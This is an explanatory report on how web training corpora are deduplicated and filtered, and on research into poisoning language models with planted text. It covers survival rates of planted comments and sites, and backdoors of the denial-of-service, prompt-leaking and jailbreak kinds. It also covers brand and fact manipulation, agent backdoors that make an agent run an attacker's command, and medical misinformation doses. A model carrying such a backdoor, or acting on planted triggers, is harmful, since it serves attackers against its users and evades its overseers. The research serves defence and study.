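A billion pages form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, too many to compare one by one. MinHash replaces each page with a short list of numbers, each produced with a different hash function. The function converts every run of words on the page into an effectively random number, always the same for the same run, and the program keeps only the smallest. Each distinct run on two pages is equally likely to produce the smallest number across both. The pages have the same smallest number only if the run that produced it occurs on both, so the probability of a match is s, the fraction of the distinct runs that the two pages share.

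Penedo and colleagues repeat the procedure with 112 hash functions, which gives 112 numbers for each page, and divide the numbers into 14 bands of 8. Two pages count as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band. A given band agrees with probability s⁸ and fails to agree with probability 1 − s⁸. The probability that all 14 fail is (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, so the probability of a match is:

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

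| Similarity s | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 99.96% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.30 | 0.1% |

Suppose two news sites print the same 400-word press release and each adds 30 words of its own at the end. Each page then has 426 runs of five words, and the pages share 396 of them. Together they have 456 different runs, so s is 396/456, or 0.87. The program matches such pages more than 99% of the time. If one page matches a second and the second matches a third, the program puts all three in one cluster. It then keeps one page from each cluster, chosen at random. If two hundred sites had printed the release with similarly small changes, the corpus would contain it about once per crawl.

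Texts that two people write independently about the same subject have low similarity. "Vitamin C does not prevent colds" and "Taking vitamin C will not stop you catching a cold" make the same claim, but they have no run of five words in common, so their similarity is 0. Longer articles on one topic share some stock phrases and quotations, but their similarity is still far below the range in which matches are likely. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that MinHash also captured lightly paraphrased or reordered text, which is consistent with the formula because light editing leaves most runs intact.

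Deduplication protects a corpus against a text copied across many sites, but not against differently worded texts that make the same claim. A developer would not want it to remove those, because honest experts who agree also make the same claim in different words. Rewording used to take forgers time, but language models now do it quickly.

The settings vary between corpora. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) used 14 bands of 9 numbers. Requiring one more number to agree in each band makes a match less likely, and under these settings a pair with a similarity of 0.75 would match about 66% of the time.

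Developers also differ on whether to compare pages across crawls. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all 96 crawls against one another, starting from the newest, which removed up to 90% of the oldest ones. The models barely improved. To find out why, the team trained one model on the text that deduplication had kept from a 2013 crawl and another on text it had removed. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages, and the team used it as a sample of bad text to derive its rules on line length and punctuation.

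When FineWeb removed duplicates across crawls, the share of junk in one crawl rose, because useful pages often stay online for years and attract copies, whereas much of the junk appeared only once. FineWeb now removes duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that stays online can appear in the dataset dozens of times. Dolma 3 removes duplicates across all crawls but later repeats documents from the higher quality tiers, so a page can also be used more than once in training.

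### Quality classifiers

The filters described so far detect specific defects. A quality classifier instead scores each page by how closely it resembles text that somebody has chosen as good. Older classifiers used Wikipedia as the model of good text, as in RedPajama, one of 16 filters that *Data Caricatures* (2025) compares. The two best-known recent classifiers are those of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM.

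To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues asked Llama 3, Meta's language model, to rate 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They told it to focus on primary and middle-school knowledge to avoid favouring highly technical pages. Rating all of FineWeb this way would have been very expensive, so they used 410,000 of the ratings to train a much smaller program, which converts a page into numbers that represent its content and calculates a score from them. FineWeb-Edu contains the pages that scored at least 3, which total 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb.

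The models' scores rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The small classifier also agreed well with Llama 3 on the pages held back for testing, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 82%. That score measures how well the classifier matches another language model's ratings of whether a page is educational, and nobody checked the 460,000 pages for factual errors.

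*Gaperon* (2025) explains that the DCLM classifier learned to tell two kinds of good example from general web text. One was OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers. The other was popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier is a fastText model, a fast and simple type that scores a page from its words and short phrases. It gives high scores to clear explanations.

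A false explanation can be as clear as a true one. Changing the boiling point of water at sea level from 100 to 80 degrees throughout a textbook page leaves the vocabulary, sentence structure and tone the same, so a classifier that relies on these features will give the page nearly the same score. Llama 3 might have marked down such an obvious error when it rated pages, but it could not have detected a false claim about a disease absent from its training data. The small classifier trained on those ratings learned only their general pattern.

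Experiments support the view that these classifiers respond to style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rephrasing a text to read like Wikipedia can raise its score from an educational classifier. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to treat shorter texts as better because the good examples happened to be shorter than the ordinary ones. The bias disappeared only when the researchers gave it ordinary examples of similar length to the good ones. The paper also argues that quality filtering helps because it removes the worst text, and that the pages it keeps do not particularly resemble the good examples.

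Some developers now also include machine-written text among their good examples. *MiniCPM4* (2025) lists textbook-style material written by a language model alongside real teaching materials. Classifiers trained on such examples may favour the explanatory style of chatbots, which would make them poorly suited to separating honest pages from mass-produced ones.

A classifier can also increase the influence of the pages it accepts. *Gaperon* calculates this effect for leaked test questions, which the DCLM classifier ranks very highly. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents and all the leaked questions are among them, the questions' share of the corpus grows by a factor of about 20. The same arithmetic applies to any group of pages that all pass the filter. If one page in a million made a false claim in the style of a textbook and all of these pages passed, their share would rise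 to one in 50,000. The classifier would probably remove all of them if they were clumsily written.

### Spam that remains after filtering

The clearest measurement of what gets through filtering is for Slovak, which has about five million speakers. FineWeb2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb, applies one set of methods to more than a thousand languages, and its makers could not check every language. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan examined the 26.5 million documents in its Slovak part. They gave a language model tools to search and sample the corpus and asked it to look for systematic defects. A native speaker then labeled samples of what it found.

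The largest discovery was a content farm, a network of sites that publishes machine-generated pages in bulk. It accounted for 1,408,437 documents, or 5.32% of the corpus, but 12.3% of the words because its pages were longer than average. The farm was almost absent before 2022 and peaked at 38.7% of the Slovak text from one crawl in 2023. The native speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled pages to be defective, compared with 2 of 25 random documents from the whole corpus.

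All these pages had passed FineWeb2's filters. The language classifier classified them as Slovak with high confidence, and deduplication had no effect because the average page had no near-copies. When Šuppa and colleagues applied stricter thresholds for language and duplication, 86.6% of the farm's pages still passed, compared with 52.0% of the other documents.

The audit also found pages that spammers had filled with keywords for adult sites. The largest group of these pages made up 0.39% of the corpus. The native speaker found only 1 of 14 pages defective in another group, which came from sites that seemed to publish machine translations. The labels recorded language and usefulness, so a fluent, well-organised page of false claims would have counted as good text.

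Slovak may be an unfavourable case because FineWeb2 has no educational classifier for it like the one used for FineWeb-Edu, although *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tests ways to extend such classifiers beyond English. Once someone had noticed the farm, it was easy to remove because all of its pages were under two domains of Firebase, a free hosting service. It was so large that a random sample of 300 documents would contain about 16 of its pages. A set of 300 planted pages in the same corpus would be much harder to find, because only about one in 300 such samples would include any of them.

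### Filters at the leading laboratories

Most of this evidence comes from corpora whose makers publish their methods. Penedo and colleagues describe the curation of training data as a closely guarded trade secret. Meta filtered the data for Llama 3 with a classifier trained on a language model's ratings, like the one for FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb team could not find out how such a classifier affects web data at scale, so it had to build its own.

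OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers, which need not follow Common Crawl's limits on pages per site or its link-based ranking. Developers such as OpenAI and Google typically filter racism, profanity and poor prose out of Common Crawl, each with its own strategy, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. The current blocklists, thresholds and examples of good text used to train the classifiers are not public, nor is the weight, if any, that the filters give to a site's reputation.

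The private filters could be much better than the open ones. A large company can afford to run a strong language model on far more pages than an academic group can, and Google has decades of experience with search spam. But the private filters could also share the open ones' weaknesses, since Meta's known methods resemble those of the open corpora. Anyone can run a page through FineWeb's published code and see which step removes it, but nobody outside the companies can do this for the corpora behind ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

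## How much planted text survives the cleaning

The Slovak content farm in FineWeb2 shows that mass-produced pages can get through curation in large numbers, but not what share of the farm's pages did, because the corpus contains only those that got through. Measuring that share requires following pages through the filters, starting from the versions the crawler saved. Graf and colleagues did this with their HalfLife method for text in the comment sections of other people's websites.

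### The estimate for a comment

HalfLife estimates the inclusion probability, which is the chance that a planted text ends up in the finished corpus. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The first factor is the chance that an outsider can place text on a page in the crawl. The second is the chance that the text remains after the crawler saves the page and software extracts its main text. The third is the chance that the page then passes the filters. The vertical bar means "given that", so each later factor covers only the texts that made it through the earlier steps.

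The team scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of pages with comments, they replaced the existing comments with their own, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the extraction program used for Dolma 3. The program kept 71.9% of the replacements. They then ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters, and 5.5% passed. Multiplying the three rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

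The 5.5% is itself the product of three filter stages. For a million crawled pages, the losses would be as follows:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 2,840 |
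| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The planted words had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. Several rounds of rewording did not significantly improve survival either. The filters assess whole pages, and a 37.5-word comment is usually a small part of one. The third factor therefore mostly measures the quality and language of other people's pages.

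The first factor is probably too high, because a page can display comments without accepting new ones from strangers. A table in the paper's appendix lists 372,883 pages with comments, of which 84,429, or 23%, let visitors post without an account. The table covers more pages than the main sample, so it must come from a different set of pages. If the same share applied to the main sample, the inclusion probability for anonymous comments would be about 0.03%. Some sites also block automated posting in ways that can't be seen in a saved page. The team posted comments only on their own test installations of WordPress, the most common comment platform, to avoid harming real sites. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a moderator deletes a comment before the crawler returns to the page.

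### What 0.13% means for 250 documents

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough for a backdoor. Graf and colleagues divide 250 by their estimated inclusion probability, which gives about 187,000 pages on which an attacker would have to attempt a comment. But this figure includes the 97% of pages that have no comments. Among pages with comments, the inclusion probability is 3.9%, so about 6,300 successfully placed comments would leave 250 in the corpus. Belief manipulation may need a different number of documents, so neither figure is an estimate of how many comments would change a model's answers.

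The paper also compares 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the Dolma 3 pool. To reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has a comment section, or about 73 million pages in an archive the size of August 2026's.

### Advertisements

HalfLife gave a very different result for advertisements. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the 1,056,481 advertising slots they examined on 330,567 archived pages. In 92.9% of the slots, the archive held only an empty placeholder, and the team could not classify most of the rest. On many sites, automated exchanges fill the advertising space each time someone opens a page, so an advertiser can appear on thousands of sites without their owners' direct approval. But the advertisement appears only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl's crawler does not do.

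Some other crawlers do run scripts, so the team also loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most slots then filled, but 75.9% of them contained a frame from another site, and browsers keep the contents of such frames separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% put text into the page, but two-thirds of this text was Google's automatic topic suggestions and the rest was stray program code. None of it came from an advertiser, so the chance that a crawler would capture an advertiser's text was effectively zero.

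Scripts also kept one propaganda network's articles out of the archive. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, examined Common Crawl's copies of pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media. The copies it checked contained no article text because scripts load the articles. The archive does contain the text of paid press releases on the same domains, which did not depend on scripts. Graf and colleagues left sponsored articles out of their study, so their result doesn't cover that kind of paid text.

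### Pages that a language model rewrites

Some developers add another step after filtering. They have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose and then train on the new version. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives this by taking pages that had already passed all the filters and asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase them paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They compared four types of planted text, with between 257 and 310 pages for each:

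| Planted text | What had to survive | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one brand is better than its rival | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the unnatural strings because a paraphrase in good English leaves them out. The harmful answers survived in 70.0% of cases, but without the trigger they could no longer work as a backdoor. The brand claims were ordinary sentences, whose meaning a good paraphrase is supposed to preserve. In about a third of the pages, the claim also kept its question-and-answer format. Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged whether the brand claims had survived, so the 65.3% survival rate depends on its accuracy.

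A developer who trained only on rewritten pages would therefore reduce the probability of including such a comment from 0.13% to about 0.09%. The reduction would probably be smaller for fake consensus pages, though nobody has tested this. The rewriter can drop a comment about car brands below a travel article as a digression, but a page written to support one claim has little content without that claim.

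### From comments to whole sites

No study has measured the inclusion probability of fake consensus pages, so any estimate has to be inferred from studies of other sites. The first factor, the chance of getting the text onto a page, would be 1 because publishers control their own pages. They also write the whole page, so the filters would judge their text instead of another site's. But their pages would lack an established site's place in the link graph, and the crawler might not find them.

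Common Crawl's link ranking limits how many pages it takes from a little-known site, but the ranking is a poor test of quality. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, compared 5.65 million hosts from one crawl. The share of a host's known pages that Common Crawl had fetched barely correlated (−0.08) with the share of those pages that a quality filter rated as good. In simulations, choosing hosts by link rank found between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as choosing hosts at random, depending on the classifier. A low rank would therefore reduce the number of fake pages in a corpus, but it would also exclude good pages from obscure sites.

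The limit can also loosen over time. DFRLab counted the archived pages of the English-language site of the Pravda network, a group of websites that spreads pro-Kremlin propaganda. The archive held 37 pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks the crawler had probably begun treating the domain as more valuable. The site was growing much faster than its archived share.

Pages on the same site also tend to pass or fail together. Ostendorff found that roughly half of the variation in quality scores lies between hosts rather than within them. If each page has a 5% chance of surviving, about 250 of 5,000 comments planted on unrelated pages would survive, and the number would rarely differ from that by more than 30. Twenty sites with 250 pages each would also leave 250 pages on average, but if all the pages on a site passed or failed together, there would be a 36% chance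 that none survived. Real sites fall between these extremes.

Ostendorff suggests that crawlers sample about three pages from each host and collect more from the hosts whose samples score well. In his simulations, this method found up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as treating all hosts equally. Such a crawler would also collect more pages from a fake site written in the explanatory style the classifiers favour.

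Site blocklists work better against a forger's own site than against comments planted on other sites, since blocking every site with a planted comment would discard large amounts of legitimate text. But a new site is unlikely to be on an existing list. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of about 4.6 million addresses, of which 4.5 million were adult sites. The list matched 0.73% of a sample of 832 million pages, and many of those pages were matched by mistake, such as pages from blogging platforms and pop culture news sites.

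Deduplication had no effect on the simulated comments, since each one was on a different page. It could remove more from a forger's sites if the pages shared text. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed copies of whole pages and repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (roughly 80 words), keeping at least one occurrence of each passage. This would remove repeats of a paragraph that appeared on all of a forger's pages but leave the text unique to each page.

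### Whole sites that reached the archive

The closest measurements are of websites that opponents of AI training set up to feed crawlers useless text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* examined eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as sources of such text. Common Crawl archived generated pages from three of them between January and June 2026, 564 different documents in total. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one relied on scripts and one had no record in the archive.

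Two of the three archived sites were mazes of linked pages filled with nearly meaningless text. FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of the pages from one, a demonstration of a tool called Nepenthes, and 69.1% of the pages from the other, on a blogger's website. They removed the rest of the blogger's pages as near-duplicates. That maze reused a small pool of text, so its 179 archived copies contained only 55 different documents.

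Text from the third site was more like what a forger would write. It came from Poison Fountain, a service that generates fluent text, mostly technical documentation, with deliberate errors. Human annotators found fabricated facts, faulty logic or other defects in 110 of 158 sampled texts. The researchers ran 968 of the service's texts through three sets of filters, along with unfiltered pages from Common Crawl for comparison. Only 28.1% of the Common Crawl pages were in English, so the last column estimates the survival rate for English pages by assuming that all the pages that passed the filters were English.

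| Filters | Poison Fountain text | Unfiltered crawl | Unfiltered crawl, English (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 8.7% | 31% |
| C4 | 50.8% | 15.3% | 54% |
| DCLM-baseline | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The error-filled text passed C4's filters about as often as an ordinary English page, and the other two sets of filters less often. The filters rejected it for its format, as they did genuine software manuals, not for its errors. A fake consensus page written in ordinary paragraphs would not have this format, so it might survive at a rate closer to the one in the last column, but this is a guess.

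The same text was about 500 times more likely to survive in C4 than in DCLM-baseline. This gap is a strong reason not to apply HalfLife's 0.13% to other corpora, since Graf and colleagues tested only Dolma 3's filters and kept only English pages. They suggest planted text could more easily make up a large share of the text in smaller languages, but they did not measure this.

Common Crawl archived 36 pages from one site, the Nepenthes maze, in two 2025 crawls that the finished FineWeb corpus covers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that a search of more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls found one of the pages. At a survival rate of 3.0%, about one page would be expected, but one survivor among 36 is also consistent with rates from about 0.1% to 15%.

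## How many planted documents change a model

Planted pages that get through curation become part of a corpus of trillions of tokens, and they can change a model only if there are enough of them. To find out how many are needed, researchers add a known amount of planted text to a training set, train a model on it and compare that model with one trained on clean text. These experiments bypass the crawler and the filters. They also use models far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, because each comparison requires several training runs from scratch.

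### Share and number

Some researchers state the dose as a poison rate, the share of training tokens that come from planted text. Others count planted documents. A simple formula converts one into the other:

N = r × D / L

Here N is the number of planted documents, r the poison rate, D the number of tokens in the corpus and L the average length of a planted document in tokens. At a poison rate of 0.1% and an average length of 1,000 tokens, an attacker needs 100,000 documents to poison a corpus of 100 billion tokens and 10 million to poison one of 10 trillion.

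A larger corpus makes an attack harder if the outcome depends on the poisoned share of the training data, because the attacker has to supply more text, but it gives no protection if the outcome depends on the number of poisoned documents. Developers usually train larger models on more text, with about 20 tokens per weight as a common rule of thumb, so the gap between the two predictions widens as models grow.

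### A backdoor from 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the two predictions against each other. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each training set at random positions. They repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

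The attack was a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The team tested the models by having them continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is e raised to the average penalty per token, so it is low for predictable text and very high for random text. The team counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

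The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not noticeably weaken the backdoor.

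The team found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a copy saved halfway through. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of planted examples switched language about equally often, whatever the rate. Models needed more examples when many fell into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must adjust its weights on planted text a certain number of times, and that extra examples within one adjustment add little.

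The German backdoor slowly weakened when the team kept training on only clean text. The team did not put its pretrained models through realistic post-training, so the figure of 250 documents applies to base models, which most people never use.

### Text that competes with a claim

A trigger phrase that occurs nowhere else has no competing text. Suppose that n planted documents continue a certain phrase in one way and m honest documents continue it in another. The probability that a base model gives to the planted continuation tends towards the planted share of these documents:

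planted share = n / (n + m)

For a unique trigger, m is 0 and the share is 1, whether the corpus has 10 billion tokens or 10 trillion. Adding honest text does not contradict the pattern, because none of it contains the trigger. The pattern still has to appear often enough for the model to learn it, which is presumably why 100 documents were too few.

A disputed scientific claim is different because m is large and grows with the corpus. If 200,000 honest documents discuss a treatment, an attacker needs about 22,000 to supply a tenth of the text on the subject. In a similar corpus ten times as large, the attacker needs about 220,000. A small attack may also add little to the false text that already exists. Dolma contains about 46,000 documents that blame vaccines for autism, so 250 more would increase that number by about half a percent.

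The formula treats the model as a tally of documents. A real model's output also depends on wording and context, and some texts may count more than others. Even so, the formula suggests that fake consensus pages pose two different problems. For an invented disease such as bixonimania, m starts at 0, as it does for a trigger, whereas for measles it is very large. The figure of 250 documents is a poor guess for measles. It may be a reasonable first guess for the invented disease, although a set of medical facts is harder to learn than gibberish.

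### Four attacks at a rate of 0.1%

An earlier experiment included belief manipulation and continued through post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens from Dolma. Planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. The team then post-trained the models as assistants. They tried four attacks:

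- **Denial of service**: post-trained models wrote gibberish after the trigger for up to 100% of prompts.
- **Context extraction**: the model repeats its prompt after a trigger, which could reveal private instructions. Poisoned models with more than a billion weights leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack.
- **Jailbreaking**: the model complies with harmful requests after a trigger. This attack did not persist. The trigger often made the answers incoherent, but the team found no consistent increase in unsafe ones.
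- **Belief manipulation**: the model favours one product over another, or a false fact over a true one. Post-trained models consistently leaned towards the planted answer.

To test belief manipulation, Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is taller. They wrote 50 questions about each pair, planted 40 of them with answers and kept 10 for testing. The planted answers to the factual comparisons were always wrong. An attack on a pair succeeded if the model gave a higher probability to the planted answer than to the opposite one. In one free-text sample, the post-trained model with 7 billion weights wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both.

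Each claim made up much less than 0.1% of the training data. The team lists seven poisoning settings, which matches four attacks at 0.1% plus three lower rates for denial of service, so one model seems to have been trained on all 100 comparisons. If the comparisons had equal shares, each had about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. This matters for the argument about competing text, because the planted answers had an effect even though the web has plenty of honest pages on the height of Everest. However, the test questions closely resembled the planted ones, and most web pages about Everest do not compare it with Mont Blanc.

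The team tested lower rates only for denial of service. The backdoor clearly persisted through post-training at 0.001%, or one million tokens, and at 0.01% it was about as strong as at 0.1%. This doesn't show how belief manipulation behaves at lower rates, because denial of service was the most powerful of the four attacks.

### Rival brands

Graf and colleagues later varied the amount of planted text in tests of belief manipulation itself. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text from Dolma 3, using about 40 tokens per weight. They trained separate models on planted texts that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they planted 40 short questions with answers and tested the model on 20 other questions. A score of 50% means the model preferred each brand equally often, and clean models scored between 51% and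 57%. Post-training used example conversations without any planted text.

The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, from a clean model of the same size. These results are for planted texts written as a conversation between a user and an assistant.

| Weights | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Post-trained, 0.001% | Post-trained, 0.01% | Post-trained, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
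| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

In the largest base model, a poison rate of 0.1% raised the score by 19.0 points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. After post-training, the difference from a clean model was 2.6 points.

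For the base models, the amount of planted text predicts the effect better than the rate does. At a rate of 0.01%, the smallest model trained on about 260,000 planted tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the model with 709 million weights trained on about 280,000 and shifted by 11.1 points. With ten times as many planted tokens, the two models again shifted by similar amounts. About 2.6 million tokens shifted the smallest model by 18.6 points, and about 2.8 million shifted the larger one by 17.6. By contrast, models trained at the same rate of 0.001% shifted by 3.0 to 11.2 points.

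This resembles the finding for backdoors, although these claims had no trigger. One likely reason is that few web pages state outright that Citroën is better than Renault, or the reverse, so the planted texts had little to compete with. Another is that larger models may learn more from each example. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the larger models also trained on more text. It also doesn't show what happens to a claim that thousands of honest pages contradict.

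The planted text was also repetitive. The 1.3-billion-weight model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.1% means 52 million planted tokens. If the 40 texts had about 50 tokens each, each text appeared about 26,000 times. At 0.001%, each appeared about 260 times. Such repetition is realistic for comments copied onto many unrelated pages. A forger who publishes whole sites would need more varied text because deduplication removes copied pages. It is unclear whether varied text would have a larger or smaller effect per token.

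### Whether larger models are harder to poison

Post-training removed more of the effect from the larger models. At a rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept 4% and 14%. If this trend held for models hundreds of times larger, planted claims would hardly affect the assistants built on them.

There are several possible explanations. Graf and colleagues used the same post-training recipe for every size, and it may have changed the larger models' answers more effectively. The larger models had also trained on up to 20 times as much honest text, which could have given them more to draw on once they had learned to answer as assistants. Larger models may also distinguish contexts better and associate a claim with the kind of page where it appeared. The team tested the base models in the same layout as the planted text but the post-trained models in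 a chat layout, so the change of layout may explain part of the drop.

The decline is also hard to measure precisely. The test had 20 questions for each of three brand pairs, so a difference of 2.6 points is one or two answers out of 60. The post-trained 1.3-billion-weight model showed about the same shift at all three rates, even though the highest was 100 times the lowest. When the team removed the labels that marked the planted texts as questions and answers, the model's shift at the 0.1% rate was −0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Fake consensus pages would look more like these unlabelled texts than like a chat transcript.

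In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for a backdoor. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then turned the models into agents, programs that carry out commands on a computer, through three stages of post-training on clean data. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command whenever a request contained a trigger. The team gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted a success if at least one attempt contained the command.

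| Weights | Trigger that can occur in ordinary requests | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts per request raises these percentages. An agent that produced the command in 8% of attempts on every request would succeed on about 93% of requests. But all three model sizes were allowed 32 attempts, so this does not explain the increase with size. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at preserving a rare association through post-training.

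Hu and colleagues also found that documents stating the rule in ordinary prose worked far better than imitation conversations. In the largest model, the success rates were 92.7% and 3.2% for the trigger that can occur in ordinary requests. Graf and colleagues had found that unlabelled text left little or no trace after post-training in their larger models, but they repeated 40 short answers, while Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 separate documents, all on the same rule. Fake consensus pages would be more like Hu and colleagues' documents, since they would also state a supposed fact in many documents. But they would face competing text, unlike the rule in the backdoor experiment.

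Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to context extraction and saw no clear pattern for their other attacks. Together, these results do not support assuming that the decline seen for brand preferences extends to commercial models. The largest model in the brand-preference experiment had 1.3 billion weights, and the largest in the experiment with the opposite trend had 4 billion. The largest model pretrained from scratch in any of these experiments had 13 billion weights, and it did not go through post-training. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable to their backdoor, but they say that confirming this would take a larger training budget than they had.

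The agent backdoor also shows that the figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to other behaviours. In a single run with the 4-billion-weight model, the team lowered the dose to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, and used the rare string as the trigger. After post-training, the agent produced the command for 1.4% of requests. The documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably made base models write gibberish. At a dose twenty times higher, 0.01% of the corpus, the success rate was only 0.8%, so random variation between runs must be large at this level.

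### Vaccine misinformation

The experiment closest to faking a scientific consensus used articles written to look like medical research. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, an open corpus that includes a large collection of medical papers.

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes experiments that began with high doses of false text. According to its supplement, the researchers used a chatbot to write 50,000 false articles, averaging 600 tokens, for each medical field they attacked, covering ten terms per field. They then trained six poisoned models and a clean one, each with 1.3 billion weights, on 31.4 billion tokens. False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training text. Even the lower rate required 157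 million tokens, about five times what 50,000 articles contain, so each article must have appeared several times in the training text.

The team then looked for the smallest amount of vaccine misinformation that still had an effect. In a passage quoted by Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they report that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 misinformation articles increased harmful content by 4.8%. The number of training tokens matches their run with a 4-billion-weight model. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica report, says that more than 10% of answers contained wrong information when vaccine misinformation made up 0.01% of the training data, and more than 7% were harmful at 0.001%.

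These articles did have to compete with reliable text. The Pile averages well over 200,000 mentions of each medical topic, according to Kowatek, and most of its medical vocabulary comes from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The planted articles were few by comparison, yet the models' output changed. This is the best evidence that a small share of false text can affect a subject with plenty of reliable writing.

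The test conditions favored the attacker. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a sentence about a disease, drug or vaccine, let it complete the passage and judged by hand whether the result could harm a patient. They read hundreds of these passages. The models were base models without the assistant training that removed most of the effect in the experiment with brands. A small base model can also write harmful passages without any poisoning because it has little medical knowledge, so the poisoned model must be compared with a clean one. The 4.8% increase is small and does not mean that the model consistently produced one false claim.

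Standard tests did not detect the poisoning. The team compared the models on questions from medical examinations and research abstracts, and on two tests of general language ability. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that scores stayed the same despite the rise in harmful completions. NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the team work, describes this result as unexpected.

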